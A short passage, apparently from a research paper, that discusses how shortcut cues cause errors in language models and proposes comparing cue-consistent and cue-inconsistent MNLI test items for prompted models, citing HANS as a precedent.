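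The largest gap in the evidence concerns the errors that shortcuts cause. Deleting nouns or hiding the question shows what a model can do without that information, but shortcuts do harm when the information is present and the cue points to the wrong answer. For fine-tuned classifiers, HANS measured that harm directly, as did comparing examples where a cue appears with its usual label to examples where it doesn't. This comparison needs no new data, so researchers could run it on any prompted model's answers to the existing MNLI test items.
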